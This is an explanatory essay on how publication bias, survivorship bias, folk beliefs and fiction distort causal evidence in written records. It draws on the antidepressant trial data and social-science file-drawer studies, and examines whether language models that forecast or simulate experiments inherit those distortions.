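# How written records misreport what causes what, and whether language models correct for it

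## Reports of actions as evidence about causes

Most of what a person knows about causes comes from other people's accounts. Few people have tested a vaccine or a poisonous mushroom, yet most have roughly accurate beliefs about both because someone else acted, saw what happened and told others. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), which draws lessons for machine learning from how people learn about causes, lists instruction, explanation and storytelling alongside direct experience as sources of causal knowledge. Writing preserves many such accounts, but unevenly. Failed attempts often go unrecorded, and advice can stay in print long after anyone had a reason to believe it. A language model, which is trained to predict text and then usually trained further to act as an assistant, learns about causes mainly from this uneven record. Whether it repeats the record's errors or corrects for them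 depends partly on how each error arose.

Reports of actions are better evidence about causes than reports of things that happened together. Across countries, chocolate consumption per head rises with the number of Nobel laureates per ten million people (the correlation is 0.791). *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that national wealth could plausibly produce the whole pattern. Settling whether chocolate contributes would take an intervention (an action that changes something on purpose), such as giving some countries more chocolate, rather than observing more countries.

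Many ordinary texts record interventions. A trial report describes what happened to patients given a drug and to patients given a placebo. A recipe draws on a cook's experience of folding in egg whites and seeing the cake rise. A customer complains that a printer stopped working after a software update. The trial is stronger evidence than the complaint because it has a comparison group, whereas the printer might have failed without the update. But all three texts record an action and what followed it, which a table of co-occurring events does not.

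### Can a model learn causes by reading?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that has only read text can learn causes from such records. Sceptics cite the "ladder of causation" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which ranks questions about what goes with what below questions about what happens if someone acts, and those below questions about what would have happened otherwise. Purely observational data cannot answer the higher questions without added causal assumptions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model predicts the next words of a fixed body of text and never acts, so sceptics conclude that it can answer only the lowest kind of question. Others reply that the text reports other people's actions and their results. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point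 out that the data in a scientific paper do not become observational when someone reads the paper instead of writing it. Sceptics can accept this and still question whether the reports are accurate. Zečević and colleagues observe that an encyclopedia article stating that temperature falls with altitude happens to be right, but nothing guarantees the same of other texts, and a model that learns causal facts by reading will learn false ones in the same way.

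In an interview that Mackenzie published as *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Pearl said that he had had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. He said that the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold when the data are text. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner before a firing squad would have lived if one of the two riflemen had not fired. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the other rifleman's shot would have killed him. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own, because it would need prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculation with the same structure. He based that judgement on a few conversations with 2023 systems.

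Lampinen and colleagues provide firmer evidence for the reply. They trained an agent only to imitate the records of an expert, which changed each of five linked variables in turn, observed the effects, and used what it learned to push one variable as high as possible. The training records left out every system in which variable D influenced variable E. When the agent later met systems in which D had the strongest effect on E, it ran its own experiments, found the link and earned close to the best possible reward. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, did something similar after seeing four worked examples. It had to work out which feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward, and it could do so even for a feature that had never been the right one in the examples, provided that the examples included explanations or reasoning.

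Both systems could act, or choose actions, at test time, and the agent's records came from a near-perfect expert who tried every relevant variable and whose outcomes were reported accurately. Ordinary writing doesn't guarantee records of that quality. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) describe a pretraining corpus as largely about causal claims, and argue that a model therefore starts with a rough sense of which real variables affect which others. They write that a model given names such as "unemployment rate" and "federal funds rate" favours economically plausible interventions before any training on the task. The accuracy of this initial sense depends on the accuracy of the claims in the corpus.

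Pooling claims without tracking where each came from makes causes harder to learn. *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, an essay on an AI-safety forum, imagines a model that predicts ice cream consumption from whether people wear shorts. The prediction works in sunny places and fails elsewhere. If the model never learns which data came from where, it ends up with a blended rule. The rule's accuracy in a new place depends on how closely the climate there matches the average in the training data, and more data of the same kind does not help. A commenter objected that his knowledge of science also came from books and papers, not from his own experiments. A co-author agreed that models would probably learn to imitate how humans talk about causes, but doubted that they would do so robustly.

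### Four distortions

The simplest distortion is that failures often go unreported. A gardener spreads coffee grounds to keep slugs off her lettuce, the slugs come anyway, and she tells nobody. Her neighbour tries it in a week when the slugs happen to leave, and posts the tip online. In science this is called publication bias, which *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* defines as occurring when a study's chance of being published depends on its results. The studies left out are usually those with null results, which show no statistically detectable effect.

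Written records also mislead when people who failed are missing from them. A restaurant owner tells a newspaper that she opened with no savings and succeeded. Reporters do not interview owners who did the same but closed within a year, because those people no longer own restaurants. Judging only by the cases that lasted is called survivorship bias.

Folk beliefs are causal claims that people pass on because other people hold them, such as the warning that going out with wet hair brings on a cold. In fiction, the plot determines what effects an action has. In a film, for example, a guard hit on the head may stay unconscious for exactly as long as the burglars need and wake up with only a sore neck.

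When failures go unreported and successes survive, the record has gaps, even though each remaining report may be accurate. The neighbour's slugs, for example, did leave. Folk beliefs and fiction instead add false statements to the record. Readers can correct for gaps by estimating how many reports never appeared and letting the few surviving reports of failure represent them. Correcting for false statements requires estimating how often that kind of source affirms things that are untrue. Trusting every published trial half as much does not reveal how many trials failed, and looking for missing reports does not correct a screenplay's account of what a blow to the head does. Many real cases need both corrections, since a useless remedy keeps its reputation partly because the people it failed did not mention it.

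### Missing reports: a selection example

Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. Their studies detect a real effect half the time (a power of 0.5) and have a false-positive rate of 0.05. They get 10 positive results from the 20 true hypotheses and 4 from the 80 false ones, which makes 14 positives and 86 nulls. Journals then publish each positive result with probability 0.9 and each null with probability 0.1.

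| | Obtained | Printed, on average | Printed ÷ probability of printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 14 | 12.6 | 14 |
| Null results | 86 | 8.6 | 86 |
| Share positive | 14% | 59% | 14% |

A reader who takes the journals at face value concludes that most experiments work. If the reader knows the probabilities that positive and negative results are published, they can divide each published count by its probability to recover the original 14 positives and 86 negatives. To recover only the share of results that were positive, they just need to know that positives are nine times as likely to be published. If they also know the power and the false-positive rate, they can estimate the number of true hypotheses, *x*, by setting the expected number of positives, 0.5*x* + 0.05(100 − *x*), equal to 14, which gives *x* = 20.

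In practice the correction is rougher. Each printed null represents ten obtained, so chance differences in how many are printed have a large effect on the estimate. Six printed nulls would give an estimate of 60 obtained, and twelve would give 120.

This correction fails entirely when journals print no nulls. The reader can still work back from the 12.6 published positives to the original 14, but the same calculation for the nulls is zero divided by zero. The journals would look the same whether researchers had obtained 86 nulls, 860 or none. The number of nulls therefore has to come from another source, such as preregistration, the public recording of a study's plan before anyone collects the data. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that automate research, likewise points out that a system cannot retrieve null results that nobody indexed.

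Statisticians use filters much like this one. One simulation in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) assumes that journals always print significant results and print the others with probability 0.1. In another, the chance of publication falls smoothly as the evidence weakens, which is probably closer to how editors and authors behave. Real readers do not know these probabilities. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) proposes two ways to estimate them, from systematic replications (repeats of earlier studies with new data) and from collections of studies on one question. Once the probabilities are known, the method also corrects the effect size (how large a difference an intervention makes), because a weak study tends to reach significance when luck has exaggerated the effect. Researchers have measured the filter directly for antidepressant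 trials.

### False reports: how far to believe a source

Testimony requires a different calculation. Suppose a neighbour recommends a remedy of a kind that works 20% of the time. This is the base rate, the frequency before any details of the case are known. She endorses 90% of the remedies that work and 60% of those that do not. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which means her endorsement is 1.5 times as probable if the remedy works as if it does not. The initial odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. Her endorsement raises the probability by only seven percentage points because she also endorses most of the remedies that do not work.

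The listener learns more from her rare objections. She rejects 10% of the remedies that work and 40% of those that do not, a ratio of 0.25, so a "no" from her lowers the chance that a remedy works from 20% to about 6%.

A source's statement is evidence for or against a claim only if the source would be more or less likely to make it if the claim were false. A neighbour who is wrong every time is as useful as one who is always right, because the listener can believe the opposite. A neighbour who endorses everything has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the 20% probability unchanged. The same is true of much fiction. A screenwriter who needs the guard out of the way writes the same scene whether or not such a blow is harmless, so the scene is no evidence either way.

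Repeated reports add evidence only if the people making them judged independently. Ten neighbours with the same habits, each judging independently, would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and raise the probability from 20% to about 94%. If they had all relied on the same almanac, it would rise only to 27%, however many neighbours there were. Copies are common in text, and training a system to predict text rewards reproducing what appears often. Chauhan warns of "ghost evidence accumulation", in which AI systems that draw on one biased literature cite one another's outputs as though they were independent, so a claim appears to gain support without any new experiment.

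### Inheriting, knowing and discounting

A language model can relate to a causal error in written records in three ways, and each needs its own test. It inherits the error if its ordinary answers repeat it, for instance by telling a parent that a child caught cold from going out with wet hair. It can identify the error if it calls the belief a myth when asked directly. It discounts the reports behind the error if it gives them less weight because of where they come from or how they were selected. The test for discounting is a task where nobody has raised the subject, such as planning a school's winter swimming lessons. Researchers have tried to teach models to discount by training them on text with labelled sources.

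A language model can correctly answer a question about a false causal belief and still fail to discount that belief in another task, because the question itself usually prompts the right answer. "Does wet hair cause colds?" resembles thousands of pages that debunk the belief, while a request for a lesson plan resembles pages that repeat it.

Distortions that models inherit from written records are harder to detect when they consist of missing reports. A model that expects most experiments to succeed may be wrong about the overall rate without holding a false belief about any particular experiment. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that models inherit this optimism from the literature, but acknowledges that the paper does not test the claim. Lee proposes testing it on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials by showing a model only what was known at the start of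 each trial and comparing its estimated chances of success with the outcomes.

An experiment with small artificial systems shows how a model can have an ability and fail to use it. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built 50 miniature worlds in which raising one quantity raised another, but the two moved in opposite directions when passively observed. Xun then trained models of about 25 million parameters in the same way, varying only the kind of records that came with each question. Given four passive observations, the model got the direction of the effect backwards in 29 worlds and right in 7. Given two observations and two interventions, it got the direction backwards in 19 and right in 18. Given only interventions, it was right in 41, and its 4 reversals were no more than measurement noise would produce.

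Xun next removed the observations from the input of the model trained on mixed records, without retraining it. The model then found the right direction in 7 of the 9 worlds tested. Doubling the number of interventions while keeping the observations did not help. The weaker evidence in the input had suppressed a skill the model already had, and a direct question about that skill alone would not have revealed this. The study is a single-author preprint about tables of numbers, and it does not cover rumours, novels or unpublished trials.

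## Antidepressant trials and the studies that were never published

Counting the trials that were never published requires a list of all the trials that took place. Such a list exists for new drugs in the United States, because a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drug and must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application. The company must also specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own checks.

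Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with published journal articles. The agency had approved the drugs between 1987 and 2004, and its reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they could not find one.

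The FDA judges a trial by its primary outcome, the measure the company chose in advance to test the drug. A trial is positive if the drug clearly beat the placebo on that measure. Turner and colleagues classed trials as "questionable" if the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several others.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | In print as positive | In print as not positive | Not in print |
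|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 antidepressant trials (94%) appeared to have positive results. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. Of the remaining 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published with a positive finding in place of the main result, and only 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment.

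The journals also made the drugs look stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each effect size as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread between patients. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average was 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. All 12 drugs looked better in the journals, by 11% to 69%. Each drug still beat the placebo when the researchers pooled all its FDA trials, so the journals had exaggerated a real effect.

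Both missing trials and misreported ones contributed to the exaggeration. By the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials raises the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the remaining rise to 0.41 comes from how authors reported the trials they published. The split is approximate because Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared in them.

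### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 paper under the same main title, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeating its comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The drugs had 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA again judged half the trials positive, and journals reported all 15 of these as positive. Journals reported 7 of the other 15 as not positive, compared with 3 of 36 in the 2008 paper's count, or 4 of 37 in the update's count of the same earlier trials.

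Six of the remaining eight trials were never published, and five of those tested one drug, vilazodone. The other two trials, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article that pooled their data and used a different method to account for patients who had dropped out. The article led with a significant result. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the primary results in the FDA's reviews, the effect was 0.10 and not significant.

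The average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation of 0.05, down from 0.10. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but that restriction favours doses that had already done well. For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the journals and the FDA agreed almost exactly.

Several things had changed between the two groups of drugs. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials that had been on a public register from the start, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials in the United States. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major role, but they note that antidepressants had also drawn lawsuits and critical publications, which might have made companies more open even without the new rules. The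 data cover only four drugs from a handful of companies, too few to separate these explanations.

### Authors who never write up a null result

The 2008 study could not show why the trials went unpublished. Companies might not have submitted them, or editors might have rejected them. Robert Rosenthal, who co-wrote the study, had named the problem of unpublished research the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts his worst case, in which journals publish only the 5% of studies that find an effect by luck, while the other 95% go unpublished.

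To find out who keeps studies from being published, a researcher has to follow them from the start. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) did this in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* with 221 survey experiments from the Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences programme. Social scientists submit proposals, other researchers review them, and the programme runs the winning experiments on representative samples of American adults. Every study had therefore passed a quality check before anyone knew its result.

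Franco and her co-authors searched for a paper on each experiment and emailed the researchers when they found none. They classed a result as strong if the data supported most or all of the hypotheses and as null if the data supported few or none. About 60% of the strong results were published, compared with 20% of the null ones. The gap arose largely because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the results they did write up, roughly 63% of the strong ones and 57% of the null ones were published, a difference that was not significant.

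Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had not written up their null results. Fifteen believed that such a paper had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of easily reached participants.

In *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese examine experiments begun in the same programme after the first study. They likewise find that significance affected whether scholars wrote up and submitted a paper, but not whether journals accepted it. Scholars still tend to leave insignificant results unwritten, but much less often than in the decade before.

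Equal acceptance rates don't show that journals are neutral. Authors may submit only the null results they think are unusually good, which would hide a bias against the rest. Authors also act on what they expect from editors. In a Springer Nature survey of 11,069 researchers, *The state of null results*, only 15% knew of journals that actively encourage null results. Among the 1,228 respondents who had published a null result, 72% reported benefits such as new collaborations, and 20% reported harm, such as damage to their career prospects.

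### Turning a null result into a positive one

Eleven antidepressant trials that were not positive were published as positive. In each case the drug had failed on the primary outcome, and the article presented another, favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles left out the failed outcome, and the other two mentioned it less prominently.

Switching outcomes can make a useless drug look effective because most trials measure many things. If a useless drug is tested on five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty outcomes, it is 64%. If an article presents only the significant one, the reader cannot tell that there were others.

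Researchers can get a similar effect by choosing the analysis after seeing the data. There are usually several defensible ways to handle dropouts or extreme values, and one of them may reach significance when the planned one does not. The desvenlafaxine article departs from the planned analysis, but an outsider cannot tell why from the article alone.

In machine learning, researchers often make a new method look better through their choice of baseline, the existing method they compare it with. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 articles they found that compared speed with a standard method, 76 (93%) contained claims that the new method was faster, 4 reported that it was slower, and 2 had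 similar or mixed results.

McGreivy and Hakim then asked whether the 76 comparisons were fair. A standard solver can run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer, so a fair comparison holds either accuracy or running time equal. Many authors instead compared the time for a rough machine-learning answer with the time for a very precise standard one. The reviewers point out that, compared this way, a standard method run at low accuracy could appear far faster than the same method run at high accuracy. Other authors used a standard method that was much slower than the best available for the problem. In all, 60 of the 76 claims (79%) relied on a weak baseline of one kind or the other.

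The reviewers reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard method won in seven. They had chosen mainly highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. They also decided which baselines counted as weak. Still, the articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, as one would expect if weak baselines had produced the large ones. An article with a weak baseline can report every timing accurately and still leave the reader with a false belief about what causes the speed-up.

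### How far the pattern reaches

In a format called Registered Reports, reviewers assess a study's question and methods, and the journal accepts the paper before anyone has collected the data, so the results cannot affect whether it is published. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 of these reports with a random sample of 152 standard psychology papers, taking the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that Registered Reports have less publication bias and fewer false positives. Researchers may also prefer the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which could explain part of the gap.

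Political scientists have much more data. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, collected the full texts of 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010 and used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to record what each abstract reported. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant finding in the abstract, and 1.7% reported only null results there.

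Briggs and colleagues calculated how many null results to expect. They took a published estimate that political science studies detect a real effect only 25% of the time and assumed, generously, that 75% of the hypotheses are true. With a 5% false-positive rate, the expected share of null results is 1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05), or 80%. A study with five independent tests would therefore get only null results about a third of the time. For these studies to make up so small a share of published work, only about 4% of them can end in a published abstract that mentions a null.

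That figure depends on assumptions, including the share of true hypotheses, which nobody can measure. Briggs and colleagues tried other values, and the chance stayed below 10%. Their method cannot distinguish an unsubmitted paper from a rejected one, or either from a paper that reports its null results only in the body. Among the abstracts of articles with a preregistered study, 6.3% reported only null results and 39% mentioned at least one, but 93% reported a significant finding. Briggs and colleagues warn that researchers who choose to preregister may differ from the rest, so requiring everyone to do it might not have the same effect.

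If journals favour significant results, and results often need luck to reach significance, published effects should shrink when researchers repeat the studies. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the largest recent test, which was part of a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Researchers tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications produced a significant result in the same direction for 49.3% of the papers, after weighting for papers with several claims. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

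Publication bias cannot explain all of the gap between the original results and their replications. The researchers replicated only positive results, and results selected for being high will be lower on average when repeated, even if every study was published. In a subsample of 200 papers, however, 89.6% of all 3,066 claims were significant, so selecting the positive ones excluded few. Some replications may also have differed from the original studies in ways that mattered. The success rate depends on how success is defined, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures, and the measure with the highest rate counts the original study as part of the evidence.

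### Registries, funnel plots and selection models

The most direct tool readers have to correct for missing studies is a registry, which shows how many trials there were, including those the journals never published. It also shows which outcome the researchers named first, so anyone can compare that with the published one. But a registration without results shows only that a trial took place. Turner and colleagues report in their update that fines for breaking the American reporting law had passed $5 billion with none collected, and that many journals that officially require registration still publish trials that were registered late or never. Registries came late to the social sciences, where Franco and colleagues could find nothing comparable in 2014.

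Without a registry, a reader can look for signs of missing studies in the published ones. A funnel plot graphs each study by its effect size and precision. Large studies cluster near the true effect, and small ones scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with weak results were not published, one side of the wide end is empty.

Funnel plots of the antidepressant trials can be checked against the FDA's data, which include the unpublished trials. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports no visible asymmetry in its funnel plots of the published data for the same 12 drugs, although the effects are between 10% and 41% smaller in the FDA's data. One likely reason is that the missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so they did not leave a gap at the wide end of the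 funnel, where small trials are plotted. Funnel plots can also be asymmetric when no trials are missing, for instance if small trials enrol sicker patients who respond more.

Selection models such as Andrews and Kasy's, which reweight published results by their chance of publication, assume that each published study reports its own result correctly. The antidepressant literature violates that assumption. Companies published 37 of 38 positive trials and 14 of the 36 others, but 11 of those 14 appeared as positive. The literature therefore contained 48 apparently positive articles and 3 openly unsuccessful ones. Dividing each count by the matching publication rate (37/38 and 14/36) gives about 49 positive trials and 8 others, or 86% positive. The true share was 51%.

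Replication avoids these assumptions by producing new data, but few fields can afford to replicate more than a sample of their claims. Registered Reports prevent the problem in the studies that use them. More than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, according to Turner and colleagues, although few major medical journals had adopted it.

### When the correction is in the training text

The FDA's reviews, the registries and the critiques of published trials are also text, so a language model may have read both the articles that present a failed antidepressant trial as a success and the 2008 paper that counts them. As with wet hair and colds, the model will probably give the correction when asked directly about these trials, but it may not when asked to summarise one of the 11 misleading articles. If the article never mentions the failed outcome, the model can catch the error only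 by connecting the article with an FDA review, which it may not have seen.

A general discount does not solve this, because the distortion varies from drug to drug. A model that had learned the 2008 result might cut every published antidepressant effect by about a quarter, the drop from 0.41 to 0.31. But vortioxetine's published effect needs no cut, and vilazodone's needs a larger one, since its effect in the 2022 update is 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. Choosing the right discount requires knowing which trials of each drug went unpublished, and for most subjects nobody has compiled that list.

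Reading the published articles more skilfully would not supply the missing information. Briggs and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini against graduate students who had trained for months, and the model was better at finding the details they wanted from each article. But a flawless tally of those abstracts would show that 94% of them report a significant finding. The estimate that 80% of tests should come out null required a figure for statistical power from another study and a guess about how often political scientists' hypotheses are right. A model predicting the result of a new experiment needs the same kind of outside information.

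## Language models forecasting experiments

Researchers have tested whether language models can predict experimental results, most extensively in the social sciences. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tests GPT-4 on an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments, each with a nationally representative sample from the United States. The paper circulated as a working paper in 2024, and *Nature* published an expanded version in July 2026. In the *Nature* version, the archive covers 119,330 participants and 469 experimental effects. Some of the studies had never been published, so the archive is less filtered than a set of journal articles.

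In a survey experiment, people read randomly assigned texts and then answer the same questions. A text's effect is the difference it makes to the average answer. Hewitt and colleagues simulated the participants instead. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article about the study in the German newspaper taz, they gave GPT-4 the design of each experiment, the answer scales and profiles of invented participants, with details like age, education, ethnicity and party. GPT-4 then estimated how each participant would respond. For example, if invented participants who read about flood damage rate a carbon tax 5.4 out of 7 on average, and those who read an unrelated text rate it 5.0, the predicted effect is 0.4 points. The researchers can compare this with the difference among real people.

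In the working paper, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters. Some of the papers might have been in GPT-4's training data, but the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been. The *Nature* version also reports high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, and for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Memorization of particular papers therefore cannot explain the result.

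### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4's predictions were also about twice as large as the real effects. They could still correlate with those effects because a correlation ignores scale. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, a forecaster who predicts 2, 4 and 6 has a perfect correlation but gets the size of every effect wrong. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, points out that such a tool may identify the better of two messages without showing whether the difference is small or large.

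The error matters to researchers who use forecasts to plan studies. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a forecast of twice the real effect leads to a sample a quarter of the size needed. A study designed to detect the predicted effect 80% of the time would detect the real one only about 29% of the time. Most such studies would end in null results, which social scientists often do not write up.

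The second archive in the *Nature* version consists of 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. GPT-4's correlations were lower here, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. taz describes these as field experiments and reports that the predictions were much less accurate. Field experiments usually measure behavior, and a message may change people's behavior less than their survey answers. If the interventions in a megastudy also have similar effects, their ranking will depend largely on chance, and no forecaster could predict it well.

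Matching human forecasters is a low standard. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted experimental results. The scientists did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that behavioural interventions have no effect, and often did worse.

Pooled forecasts can be much more accurate than individual ones because individual errors partly cancel. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found that the pooled forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the effects in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.07 for those of the earlier GPT-3.5. But pooling does not remove errors that all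 the forecasters share, and taz reports that the human forecasts in the *Nature* study overestimated effects in the same way as GPT-4's. Bickley notes that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, so some of their errors must differ.

### Simulating published experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, took 156 experiments from articles published between 2015 and 2024. They randomly chose ten suitable articles from each of five leading psychology and management journals. They excluded designs that a model cannot take part in, such as those with physiological measurements or group interaction. The original participants had read short scenarios and answered questions about them.

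They then gave the scenarios to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, one experimental condition at a time, and collected as many answers as the original study had participants. They counted an effect as reproduced if the simulated effect was significant and had the same direction as the original. In the table below, a main effect is the influence of one factor, and an interaction means that one factor's influence depends on another. Effect sizes are given as Fisher's *z*, a transformed correlation.

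| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant main effects reproduced | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Significant interactions reproduced | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Average main effect, people | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Average main effect, model | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Main effects significant in the simulation but not among people | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Difference between groups, compared with people | +147% | +271% | +234% |
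| Standard deviation, compared with people | −45% | −52% | −44% |

The simulations reproduced most of the published main effects, but the simulated effects were two to three times too large. Where people had shown no significant main effect, the models still produced one in 68% to 83% of cases.

Cui and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the articles. GPT-4 reproduced 75.0% of the significant main effects in older studies and 68.2% of those in studies published after 2022, a difference that was not significant. It also did about equally well on highly cited and less cited papers. These checks would detect memorisation of particular results, but not a general tendency to predict success, learned from reading about thousands of successful experiments.

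GPT-4 did worst on studies involving race, where it reproduced 41.5% of main effects, compared with 76.8% elsewhere. Cui and colleagues suggest that it gives socially desirable answers even in hypothetical situations, possibly because of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Claude showed no significant gap between studies involving race and the rest. GPT-4's effects also exceeded the human ones by less in studies involving race than in others.

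As with the antidepressants, no single discount would correct the exaggeration, because it varies by subject and model. A reader would need results from real people in similar experiments to know how much to subtract. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) write in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have limited guidance on when such simulations support valid conclusions about human behaviour.

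### Inherited optimism or too little variation

The models may exaggerate effects because they learned from a literature that leaves out failures. Another possible reason is that the simulated people are too alike. Standardised effects, like those for the antidepressants, are divided by the spread within each group, so they grow when simulated people give nearly the same answer, even if the model predicts the difference between the groups correctly.

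If two groups of 100 people differ by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.17 and is not significant. A model can reproduce the 0.25-point difference exactly and still produce a significant result if its answers vary less than people's do. With a standard deviation of 0.83, about 45% lower, the standardised effect becomes 0.30, which is significant.

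Comparing the two parts of the ratio, the difference between groups and the standard deviation, helps to separate these explanations. Low variation alone would not change the difference between groups, but Cui and colleagues found that this difference was 147% larger in GPT-4's simulations than among people. The standard deviation was 45% smaller. Alone, the larger difference would multiply the standardised effect by about 2.5, and the smaller standard deviation would multiply it by about 1.8. The corresponding factors are 3.7 and 2.1 for Claude, and 3.3 and 1.8 for DeepSeek. Cui and colleagues conclude that exaggerated differences are the main cause and that low variation contributes.

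The ranking is less certain than those figures suggest. GPT-4's larger difference between groups and smaller spread would together multiply the effect by about 4.5, yet its average effect was only about twice the human one, so the average changes cannot describe a typical study. The percentage change in the difference can be very large where the human groups barely differed, and a few such studies could pull the average up. The confidence interval for GPT-4's increase in the difference runs from 69% to 226%. At the lower end, the larger difference would matter slightly less than the smaller spread.

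Other researchers have directly changed how much a language model's answers vary by adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable words. A low temperature makes repeated answers more alike. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) simulated 14 psychology experiments at several temperatures, using GPT-4o and three much smaller open models. At the two lowest settings, 12 standardised effects exceeded 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. No effect exceeded 2.0 in the human replication project they used for comparison. Raising the temperature shrank the effect in most of the studies.

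Cui and colleagues ran a similar check on 64 effects with GPT-4 and found almost no change in the average effect, which was 0.172 at temperature 0, 0.154 at 0.5 and 0.161 at 1.0. However, they had picked studies in which GPT-4 had produced at least one borderline result, which probably excluded studies with almost no spread. Low variation can therefore produce absurd effects in extreme cases, but it does not explain all of the ordinary exaggeration.

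Raising a model's temperature also cannot make its answers vary as real people's do. It adds randomness around the model's most likely answer, whereas people differ because they have different experiences and characters. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, had earlier found that GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time on some questions.

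Fine-tuning on real answers may help more. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Their strongest model's predictions for unseen studies were 36% more aligned with the distribution of real responses. Individual responses include those of people whom the treatment did not affect, but a model cannot learn from them which experiments were never made public.

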